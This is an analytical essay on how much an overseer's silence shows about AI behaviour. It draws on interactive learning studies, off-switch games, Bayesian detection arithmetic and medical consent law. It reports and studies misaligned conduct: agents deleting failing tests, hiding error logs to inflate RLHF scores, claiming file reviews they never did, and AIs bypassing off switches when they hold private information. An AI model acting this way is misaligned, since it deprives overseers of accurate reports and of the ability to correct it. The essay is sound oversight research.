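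| Inactive | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Little either way | 3 | 10 |

Silence was a clear sign of approval only from the punishment-focused trainers, who account for ten of the 746 sessions. Reward-focused trainers, whose silence suggested disapproval, account for 184. They made up a large share of the volunteers partly because Loftin and colleagues had advertised in two online communities for dog trainers, but reward-focused training was also the second most common habit among the paid workers.

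These figures show that an engineer cannot simply assume the punishment-focused pattern. They do not show that silence usually means disapproval when someone supervises a working system, because the participants were teaching a beginner and had a reward button they expected to use. A person watching a fairly competent robot has less reason to keep praising it.

Suppose half of an agent's actions are correct, and a reward-focused trainer stays silent after 10% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones. When she is silent, the action was wrong 90% of the time, but an agent that assumes she is punishment-focused will conclude that it was probably right, with the same 90% confidence.

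Counting silence as zero, halfway between a reward of +1 and a punishment of −1, can lower the score of a correct action. One of the algorithms that Loftin and colleagues tested counted silence this way and averaged the scores for each action. If a trainer rewards a correct action once and then stays silent the next nine times, the action's average falls from 1 to 0.1, although she may have stopped rewarding it only because the agent had learned it.

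Loftin and colleagues' solution, I-SABL, is an algorithm that learns during training how each trainer uses silence. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown which action is correct in some situations, I-SABL checks how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and incorrect actions there, and uses that pattern to interpret her silence elsewhere. With human trainers, it reached a fully correct policy significantly more often, and in fewer steps, than a version that ignored silence. Silence can therefore be useful evidence, but the algorithm needs some explicit feedback from the same trainer to interpret it.

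Trainers' habits can also change during a session. In the first volunteer study, about 7% of sessions began as reward-focused and ended as balanced, perhaps because people started to punish rare mistakes once the dog was mostly right. Loftin and colleagues estimate that about 8.5% of the volunteers' judgements were wrong, but this estimate covers only explicit rewards and punishments, because the researchers could not tell whether a trainer who did nothing had misjudged the action.

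### Changing what silence means by changing the instructions

Engineers can also tell people how the system will interpret their silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 volunteers who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a good move and another for a bad one. On average the volunteers were silent for 30% of the moves. They received no guidance about silence at first, but the researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take it to mean he had made no mistake, and the other half that he would take it to mean he could have done better. Both groups watched the earlier videos again in mirror image, so they judged the same moves without recognising them.

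Cederborg and colleagues then used each set of judgements to guide a learning agent and measured its average score over 1,000 games. On one of the two boards, the agent averaged 354 with no teacher. It averaged 371 with judgements from people who believed silence meant approval, 410 with judgements from people who believed it meant disapproval, and 413 with judgements from people who had received no guidance about silence. Scores on the other board followed the same order, with smaller gaps.

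Telling people that their silence would count as approval therefore removed most of the benefit of having a teacher on that board. This is probably because they stopped pressing the key for moves that were merely reasonable, as the instructions allowed. The basic learning algorithm counts only key presses, so it would have missed this unspoken approval. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that an agent has to interpret silence according to what its trainers have been told.

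The volunteers knew in advance from their instructions how others would interpret their silence, just as the board members in Simmons's example know from the chairman's announcement. But the instructions could not make the volunteers better at Pac-Man. Someone who cannot tell a good move from a bad one may stay silent under either set of instructions.

### Chat systems that learn from what users do next

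Most people who talk to a chatbot never rate its answers, but they do react by thanking it, rephrasing the question, complaining or moving on to something else. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) used these reactions as training data without asking for ratings.

The researchers tested the idea with a game. A person and an AI model both see ten abstract shapes, and only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes the targets over several turns, and the model selects or deselects shapes. After each round of games, a copy of the original model reads the conversations and labels the person's reply to each move as positive or negative, or in some versions neutral. The prompt for this step lists words such as "good" and "yes" as typical positive feedback, and adds that people may also "simply move on to the next stage".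 The researchers then train the playing model on the labelled moves before the next round.

After six rounds, the model's win rate had risen from 31% to 82%. The original model won only 33% of games when the researchers brought it back in the last round, so the increase did not come simply from players learning to work around its weaknesses. The labels were also fairly accurate. When the labelling model labelled a reaction positive, human annotators rated it positive or neutral more than 90% of the time.

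Moving on is good evidence in this game because the player knows the right answer and can see at once which shapes the model has selected. If the model picks the wrong shape, the player has to correct it to win. A user who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may not know the right answer, so she may thank it and ask her next question because the answer sounded right. The same prompt could label that reaction positive, and the annotators might well agree, since they were judging whether the person seemed satisfied.

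The method has some protection against reading too much into a user's reaction. Chen and colleagues prompt the labelling model to lean towards "negative" when a reply sounds neutral. They also leave out the last move of every game, because nobody replies to it, so closing the window doesn't count as approval. But their most successful version trained only on moves with positive labels. When the labelling model wrongly treats moving on as approval, the trained model learns to repeat the mistaken move.

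Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may be more complex in other tasks, such as summarising documents, and that malicious users could reward harmful answers. Ordinary users can also mislead the model without meaning to, because they often ask it about things they don't know.

### The off-switch game

The methods so far use silence to improve a system's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead uses it in a mathematical model of when a robot would have a reason to let a human switch it off. In the model, that reason depends on what the robot can learn from a human who leaves the switch alone.

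The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. Both players receive the same payoffs, so the robot wants to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for the human to switch it off or let it go ahead.

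| Robot's choice | If the human chooses "off" | If the human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. On average, waiting is worth E[π(U)U], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. Without waiting, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, whichever is larger. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

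Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who allows the action when U is zero or more and switches the robot off when U is negative. With such a human, Δ is never negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. The human replaces every negative outcome with 0 and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so the resulting average cannot be lower than either E[U] or 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is greater than zero and waiting is strictly the best choice.

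Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to an action being worth +10 and probability 0.3 to it being worth −20. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it waits, a rational human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The incentive to wait, Δ, is 7 − 1 = 6, the expected loss that the human prevents.

Before it waits, the robot is 70% sure that the action is good. If the human then leaves the switch alone, the robot can be 100% sure, because this human would have stopped a bad action. No other scheme described here draws such a strong conclusion from silence. The conclusion is valid only because the model assumes that the human knows the action's value and chooses accordingly.

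Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this part of the model crucial and show what happens without it. Suppose the human's choice has nothing to do with U, and she allows any action half the time. In the same example, waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and acting at once is worth 1, so Δ is −0.5. If she allows everything, waiting is also worth 1, and Δ is 0. The robot then learns nothing from her silence and has no reason to keep the switch working. The guarantee can also fail in less extreme cases, where the human makes random errors or sees only part of what the robot knows.

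The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it assigns the bad outcome a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so Δ is only 0.2. A small loss from waiting, which the game leaves out, could then outweigh that incentive.

### Agents that run until interrupted, and complaint counts

In the off-switch game, the robot announces its plan and waits for an answer. Many AI agents carry out long tasks without waiting at each step, and rely on the user to interrupt if something looks wrong. Some ask permission for certain actions, though a user may click "allow" without reading the request. Treating an uninterrupted run as approved assumes that the user was watching, could recognise a problem and had time to stop it. Interrupting an agent after it has sent a confidential file to the wrong person does not undo the disclosure.

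Companies that judge a product by its complaints assume that users will notice errors and report them. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 users the wrong deadline for a tax return. Perhaps 50 find out before the product's next review, and five of those complain. If the company counts the other 995 answers as correct, it will conclude that the chatbot was right 99.5% of the time. If complaints later fall, the company may have fixed the problem, or the users who found out may have stopped using the chatbot.

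## How much evidence an overseer's silence carries

### The two jobs of silence

The comparison with medicine has a weakness. A patient who consents to an operation waives a right of her own, but an engineer who watches an AI agent update a hospital's prescription records has no power to waive the rights of a patient harmed by a wrong dose. Her job is to notice when the agent goes wrong, so a critic could say that the rules of consent don't apply to her.

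An overseer cannot waive other people's rights, whether she speaks or stays silent. Schemes that rely on her silence treat it both as authorisation, which lets the agent carry on and makes somebody answerable for the result, and as evidence that the behaviour was acceptable. Silence can provide either one without the other. A man may allow an agent to bet his savings on a horse, but his permission is no evidence that the horse will win. An outside tester may have no authority to approve a product, yet her failure to find a fault may be good evidence that it works.

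Authorising an act has conditions much like those of valid consent, even when nobody's body is at stake. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person. If he exceeds his authority, that person can approve the act afterwards and is then bound by it. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott explains in *Ratification* that this approval counts only if the person knows all the material facts and approves that particular act. *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction from the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of the relevant events. Someone who learns everything and says nothing has not yet approved the act, according to DeMott. But a court may infer approval if past dealings have given her silence a meaning, or if she keeps the benefit of what the agent did.

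The same conditions affect how much evidence silence carries, because a person who has not seen the facts, does not understand them or dares not speak is less likely to object when something is wrong. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that asking patients to consent to research on their anonymised health records may do little to protect them, because the main risk is a breach of data security, which few patients can judge.

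### When the absence of an objection is evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined when the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" holds. He measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under each of two hypotheses. In one of his examples, a net lets every small fish escape. A catch of only large fish is then just as likely from a lake full of small fish as from a lake with none, so it doesn't favor either hypothesis. With a finer net, the same catch would be good evidence that small fish are rare.

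An overseer's silence works the same way. It is evidence of good behaviour only if she is more likely to be silent when the behaviour is good than when it is bad. Three numbers determine how strong the evidence is. Let q be the probability, before she reacts, that the behaviour is unacceptable. The objection rate d is the probability that she objects if it is unacceptable, and the false alarm rate f is the probability that she objects if it is acceptable. Bayes' theorem then gives

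P(bad | silence) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unacceptable (q = 10%), and the overseer objects to 2% of the acceptable ones. She is then silent about 882 of the 900 acceptable actions. If she catches 90% of the unacceptable ones (d = 90%), she is also silent about 10 of those, so 10 of her 892 silences, or about 1.1%, are about unacceptable actions. The table shows the results for lower values of d, with everything else unchanged.

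| Objection rate d | Probability of bad behaviour after silence | Probability of bad behaviour after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 83% |
| 30% | 7.4% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. They show that silence can be strong evidence or no evidence at all. An overseer with d = 2% objects to good and bad actions equally often, so her silence leaves the probability unchanged at 10%. If d falls below f, silence becomes mild evidence of bad behaviour. This could happen with a reviewer who complains about correct but untidy code and approves faulty code because it looks professional.

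In the 30% row, an objection from the overseer raises the probability of bad behaviour from 10% to 63%, while her silence lowers it only to 7.4%. It can therefore be sensible to stop an agent whenever she objects without treating it as safe when she doesn't. With f at 2%, she would have to catch about half of all bad actions for her silence to halve the odds that something was wrong. The rational human in the off-switch game is the extreme case, with d at 100% and f at 0, which is why the robot there could be certain after a silence.

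Measured rates can be far from that ideal. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system's ratings of instructional videos. The researchers had changed some of the ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If 10% of the ratings were wrong, an expert's silence would lower the probability of an error only to about 6.5%. The conditions also favoured the experts, who had already rated the videos themselves and had been warned that the AI could be wrong. The researchers kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video.

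An overseer can catch more errors by objecting more readily, but she will also object to more good work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test which counts only the errors a person catches favors people who object more. It uses signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell signal from noise, to separate a checker's ability, called sensitivity, from her readiness to object. Sensitivity is Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. For the video experts it is about 1.13. At that sensitivity, they could catch 90% of the errors only by objecting to about 56% of the correct ratings. Their silence would then be better evidence, leaving a 2.5% chance of an error when q is 10%, but they would be silent about only 41% of the ratings. A company that wants its AI to save people work may not accept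 so many objections.

### Four steps from bad behaviour to an objection

Suppose a coding agent cannot get a program to pass one of its tests, so it deletes the test. For the user to object, the deletion has to appear somewhere she will see it. She has to notice it and understand that the test was checking something important. The agent's description of the test as "obsolete" must not talk her out of her concern. Finally, she has to say something, although it is late and the rest of the work looks good. The objection rate is roughly the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

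d = P(shown) × P(understood) × P(not steered) × P(voiced)

If each factor is 0.9, d is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so an overseer who does well at every step still misses a third of the bad behaviour. If understanding alone drops to 0.2, d falls to about 0.15. With q at 10% and f at 2%, the chance of bad behaviour given silence is then 8.8%, compared with 3.8% when understanding was 0.9. Perfecting the other three factors would raise d only to 0.2, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed the smallest of them. Making it easier to object, for example by adding a larger "stop" button, would therefore do little to help.

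The product leaves out objections that are right by luck. An overseer who objects to 2% of all actions will object to some bad ones she has not understood, so when one of the steps fails completely, d is usually close to f rather than zero. It falls below f only if something about the bad behaviour, such as a reassuring explanation, makes her less likely to object than usual.

Vets use the same arithmetic for outbreaks of disease. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, asked vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia how likely each step is in the discovery of foot-and-mouth disease on a small cattle farm. The vets put the chance that an infected animal shows signs at 95%, that the farmer sees them at 95%, and that he calls a vet at 70%. They were certain that the vet would suspect the disease and send a sample and that the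 laboratory would test it, and they put the chance of a positive result at 99%. Multiplying these gives a 62.5% chance that the disease is discovered. A perfect laboratory test would add less than one percentage point, while a farmer who always called would raise the total to 89%. The figures are the vets' general impressions, but they show why a country with an excellent laboratory can still learn little from farms that report no disease. Cameron and colleagues also note that watching for symptoms cannot detect an infection that causes none.

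Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight of AI in a similar way in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They ask whether overseers have the right information, can detect the relevant cues and interpret them correctly, and are able to intervene. They treat bias as part of interpretation. Steering is a separate factor here because an agent can persuade an overseer that its action was fine even when she understands exactly what it did.

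### Why greater capability can weaken the evidence

A more capable model can lower the first three factors without intending to deceive. It can do more work between checks, so the overseer sees a smaller share of it. Its work can be harder to follow. It can also write more persuasive explanations, including of its mistakes. The fourth factor depends more on the overseer's time, tools and confidence than on the model.

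Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe some of these problems in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for safety research. They expect agents to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could correct the name in seconds but might never check it, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. They also warn that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They argue that these problems should be expected, but they do not measure how far d falls.

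Errors can also become harder to catch because there are fewer of them. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so checking a highly accurate system can take more work than checking a mediocre one. Someone who has read 200 correct summaries in a row probably doesn't read the next one as carefully as the first.

But a better model may also behave badly less often, which lowers q. Compare a mediocre model, with q = 10% and an overseer who catches 90% of its bad actions, with a better one, with q = 1% and an overseer who catches 10%. If f is 2% in both cases, the probability of bad behaviour after silence is about 1.1% for the mediocre model and 0.9% for the better one. The better model is slightly safer, but the overseer's silence contributes almost nothing to that, because the probability was already 1% before she looked. Confidence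 in that model has to rest on the evidence that q is 1%. If the only evidence is that nobody objected in the past, the reasoning is circular.

Greater capability could also make oversight easier. A model that reports its own mistakes and explains its work clearly raises the first two factors. Whether d rises or falls therefore depends on how the model uses its abilities, and an overseer can't infer that from the fact that she hasn't objected.

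### Many silences and one blind spot

A natural remedy for a weak overseer is to add more overseers. Suppose ten reviewers look at the same action, each with d = 30% and f = 2%, and none objects. If their misses are independent, the probability that the action is bad falls from 10% to about 0.4%, so ten poor reviewers would be better than one good one.

Reviewers' misses may not be independent. Suppose that no reviewer can recognise 70% of bad actions, so reviewers object to these only as often as they object to good actions. Each reviewer catches 95% of the remaining bad actions. Each still objects to about 30% of bad actions overall, and one silence still lowers the probability of bad behaviour to 7.4%. But ten silences lower it only to 7.2%, and a thousand would do no better, because the first reviewer already catches nearly all the bad actions that any of them can recognise.

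In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all of them together caught 93 because they missed different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study shows that reviewers who differ on many errors can still share a weakness in detecting one kind. It does not show how much evidence these systems' silence provides, because Litvak did not measure false alarms.

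Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlaps to be common in AI research, because copies of a model share weights and training data, and the people who check them share biases. Ten instances of one model reviewing each other's work could easily provide closer to one reviewer's worth of evidence than ten. The same is true of a thousand customers who all read the same misleading summary.

### Three thousand cases without an objection

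If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no such event would be only about 5%. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. If 3,000 patients have taken the drug without suffering it, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

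For an AI system that has handled 3,000 cases without an objection, the rule limits the rate of behaviour that people object to, not the rate of bad behaviour. To get a limit on bad behaviour, one has to divide by d:

upper limit on bad behaviour ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If overseers catch 90% of bad behaviour, the limit is still about 0.1%. If they catch only 2%, it is 5%. If the system behaved badly in 150 of the 3,000 cases, these overseers would object to three of them on average, and there is about a 5% chance that they would object to none. Reaching a limit of 0.1% with them would take 150,000 cases without an objection. In the earlier example of the wrong tax deadline, five users in 1,000 complained, so d was 0.5%. With that d, 3,000 cases without a complaint would be compatible with an error rate of 20%. These figures are also illustrative and assume that d is the same in every case. If the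 system has a kind of failure that nobody can recognise, no number of cases without an objection puts a useful limit on how often it happens.

Medical and veterinary experts ask about detection for the same reason. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who read that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that when European officials assess whether a country is free of scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, their confidence depends on the accuracy of the test as well as the number of animals tested. Drug regulators' guidance also advises companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

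A long silence can be a reason for suspicion. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups in which every witness picks the same suspect. They assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that in 1% of line-ups some bias leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. Unbiased witnesses make mistakes, so once enough witnesses agree, bias becomes the more likely explanation.

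If overseers mistakenly object to 2% of acceptable behaviour, 3,000 mostly acceptable cases should produce about 60 unnecessary objections. The 5% limit therefore makes sense only if false alarms are almost unknown, or if the company counts only the objections it upheld after investigating. If the company expected 60 false alarms and received no objections at all, then most likely nobody was looking, or the complaints went to an inbox that nobody reads.

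## Disclosure: behaviour the overseer is not shown

If an agent deletes a failing test, the user may not object simply because they never learn that the test is gone. Courts and philosophers have debated how much a doctor must tell a patient, and their answers can be applied to a model that reports on its own work.

### How much a doctor must disclose

Nobody can tell a patient everything. People joining a drug trial need to know its main risks, but not the history of the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what a doctor has to mention. The professional standard requires what doctors in the field conventionally mention. The reasonable person standard requires what a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard requires what the particular patient would find relevant given his own values, even unusual ones.

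Suppose a wrist operation carries a tiny risk of slight numbness in one fingertip. Surgeons may not usually mention it, and most patients may not care. But a professional violinist would care a great deal, so under the individual standard, a surgeon who knows her patient is one has to tell him. The professional standard was once the main one, but American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from it because doctors turned out to have no settled convention about what to mention, and judges thought patients should decide which facts matter to them.

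Lying about relevant facts violates all three standards, but a doctor can also deceive a patient without lying, for example by describing a hopeless prognosis in Latin terms to keep his spirits up. The encyclopedia counts this as deceit even if she uses the Latin only to impress him, provided she foresees that he won't understand it. Partial disclosure has more defenders. Some patients develop a side effect because they expect it, and most philosophers who discuss such cases support withholding some information when a warning would predictably cause severe symptoms.

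Bromwich and Millum explain that deceit and partial disclosure undermine consent because a researcher who withholds a known risk chooses what the participant gets to consider, and so takes over part of a decision that belongs to him. They call it fraudulent disclosure when someone asking for consent voluntarily withholds or misrepresents a fact she knows, and has reason to believe that fact would bear on the other person's decision. She doesn't need a bad motive. The researchers in Brooklyn meant to spare their patients alarm, but their worry about the word "cancer" was evidence that the patients would have wanted to know.

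### Why disclosure and understanding are separate requirements

Bromwich and Millum's two drug trials suggest that a doctor has to disclose facts for reasons beyond helping the patient understand them. The participants understood the same risks, yet only one of them gave valid consent. If disclosure served only understanding, the facts the doctor must disclose would be the same as the facts the patient must understand.

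Millum and Bromwich's later *What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021) gives an example in the other direction. A participant has to understand that signing the form gives consent, but the researcher doesn't have to say so if everybody already knows it. On their view, he must understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to agree to. The researcher must disclose much more, in a way that gives him a fair opportunity to understand it. In one of their cases, a woman with Parkinson's disease hears that a drug may cause "blockade of transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart". She cannot tell whether the study is safe for her, so the researcher has not properly disclosed the risk.

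They also consider a researcher who has never heard of a risk that most specialists in her field know about. She conceals nothing, so the participant's consent may still be valid, but she has failed in her professional duty to know about the risk. The same distinction applies to software agents. An agent that overlooks a bug will produce the same report as one that finds the bug but leaves it out. The user won't object to either report, even though the first agent needs to get better at finding bugs and the second needs to report what it has already found.

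Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), agrees that the two requirements are separate but thinks patients must understand more. In his example, a physician removes a patient's prostate without telling him that the operation will make him sterile. The patient signed the consent form but was unwilling to become sterile. Dougherty argues that the physician cannot justify the operation by pointing to the signature, because he obtained it by failing in his duty to help the patient decide. If sterility had made no difference to the patient, the physician would still have been negligent, but his omission would not have caused the consent.

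Dougherty thinks consent can also fail because the patient doesn't understand the operation's purpose and risks well enough, even if the physician has done everything he could. Some facts fall under both the disclosure and the understanding requirements, but each requirement also covers facts the other doesn't. Whichever account is right, an overseer may understand everything she is shown and still lack the one fact that would have made her object, or she may have every fact and be unable to use it.

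### What the standards would require of a model's report

Suppose a coding agent has repaired a program and writes a short summary for the user. The professional standard requires the summary to include what such summaries normally include. This is a weak requirement because agents have no long-established profession to set the convention, and their usual reports leave out a lot.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much coding agents omit from their reports to users. They asked 4,799 questions about the state of the work across 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record of the agent's work could recover 92.7% of the answers, while readers with only its reports to the user could recover 52.0%. The largest share of the missing information concerned things the agent had mentioned in too little detail. After 30 repairs that the researchers had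 verified as successful, the gap was still 34.8 percentage points.

A reasonable user wouldn't want all of that information, but she would probably want to hear about failed attempts, workarounds and unresolved risks. She would also expect an agent that claims to have reviewed her files to have opened them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. In runs with such false claims, the agent was also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted than in runs where it opened every file.

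The individual standard would require the agent to consider what this user has said she cares about. If she has told it never to touch the customer database, she will want to know that it opened the database, even if it changed nothing. The agent has one advantage over a doctor in meeting this standard, because the user's instructions are often written down in the conversation. It may still miss preferences she has never stated.

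On Bromwich and Millum's account, if an agent has reason to expect that a fact would make the user object, that is a reason to report it. Training that rewards an agent whenever nobody objects encourages it to leave the fact out, since the omission makes an objection less likely.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill hold a more permissive view in medical ethics, that patients mainly need ready access to information in case they suspect abuse. The agents Xu and colleagues tested would do well by that standard, because they answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. This also suggests that most of the gaps in their reports were not due to ignorance. But a supervisor has to suspect a problem before she can ask about it, and Xu and colleagues point out that she cannot investigate a failure she never heard of.

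Researchers who study misreporting can face the same difficulty. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study by Tang and others, who found agents claiming actions they had not performed and successes they had not achieved. Tang and others identified these cases from conversations where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. That method can show what kinds of false report occur, but it misses every report that fooled the developer.

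### An off-switch game with hidden information

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows exactly what the AI's action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human is still perfectly rational and the AI's objective is still identical to hers, but each may see only part of the situation.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The AI has code for the job, either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0. Only the human knows the version, and only the AI knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

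| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 (files deleted) | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing deleted, no damage) | +5 (files deleted faster) |

Suppose the AI always waits for the human's decision. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she switches the AI off. If she has version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so she lets it go ahead. Over the four combinations, the average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = +1.

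With version 2.0, she therefore lets legacy code run at a loss of 1. She would refuse if she could see which type of code it was. Her decision is correct given what she knows, and more care would not improve it.

Her silence is also no evidence of whether the action is bad. She stops one of the two bad combinations and one of the two good ones. Her objection rate and her false alarm rate are therefore both 50%, and the probability that the action is bad is 50% before she decides and after she lets it proceed. The switch is still worth having, because preventing the crash gains more than giving up the successful deletion loses. If the AI ran the code every time, the average would be only +0.5.

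The best policy in this game is for the AI to run legacy code immediately and wait only when the code is modern. The human then stops modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = +7/4. The AI bypasses the off switch half the time, although it has no aims of its own. Running legacy code on version 2.0 still loses 1, but the human now gets the +3 from legacy code on version 1.0, which she used to block.

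If the AI could tell her which type of code it had and then wait, she would stop both bad combinations and allow both good ones, and the average would rise to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = +2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it always waits for the human under at least one of the best policies.

Smaller improvements in communication can make the AI wait less often under the best policy. Garber and colleagues construct games in which this happens when the AI can send a few more messages, or when the human has more information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number, and the average result is +1. If she knows the whole number, the average rises to +4/3, but the AI asks her about only one of the two types of code.

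This is partly because a human can learn something from being asked. Under the best policy in the File Deletion Game, she can infer from a request for permission that the code is modern, which she could not do if the AI asked every time. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a similar effect. If the AI in that model asks in every situation, the human cannot tell the situations apart and may shut down a good proposal.

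Garber and colleagues also prove that when the human knows nothing relevant that the AI does not, at least one of the best policies has the AI never wait for her decision, which therefore adds nothing. When she knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always wait without loss. Private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown, a finding that *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as directly relevant where there are capability gaps.

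These results are not a good argument for removing off switches. They assume the AI shares the human's goals perfectly, and people want an off switch largely in case it does not. A real user also usually knows something the AI doesn't, if only what she wants. But if everything she knows about an action comes from the AI, her allowing the action is not an independent check on the AI's judgement.

### Training on what the evaluator sees

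Training that rewards an AI for looking good changes its incentives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a model's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the original model towards behaviour with a high predicted score. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the people see only part of what the model did.

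They compare two measures of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. J is its true average value to the evaluator. J_obs is the average value that she would expect after seeing only what appears on her screen. Standard RLHF looks for the policy with the highest J_obs. The two measures differ by the evaluator's mistakes:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Here E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the policy's behaviour, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

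- Deceptive inflation is behaviour that increases her overestimation (a higher E⁺) and looks better to her (a higher J_obs).
- Overjustification is behaviour that reduces her underestimation (a lower E⁻) but is worse in fact (a lower J).

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best, provided that what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

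In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log of the results. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the evaluator values a failed installation at −5 and no attempt at 0. If she sees the error, she scores the run at −5. If she sees no message about the installation, she might think there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she scores the run at −1. Hiding the error improves the agent's score by 4, though the installation still fails. These numbers are invented, but in Lang and colleagues' simulations, the agent did learn to hide errors when the evaluator was not suspicious enough of an empty log.

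Greater suspicion can cause the second failure. Some installers print nothing when they succeed. If an evaluator assumes that an empty log means the agent skipped the job, she will give a good installation a low score, and the agent will learn to print a long log. The log gives her more accurate information, but not enough to justify the effort of reading it. An evaluator therefore cannot protect herself just by deciding whether to trust empty logs.

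The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever raises the score. But the examples were deliberately simple and used a simulated evaluator, and the theorem does not establish how often real training meets its conditions or how large the resulting errors are.

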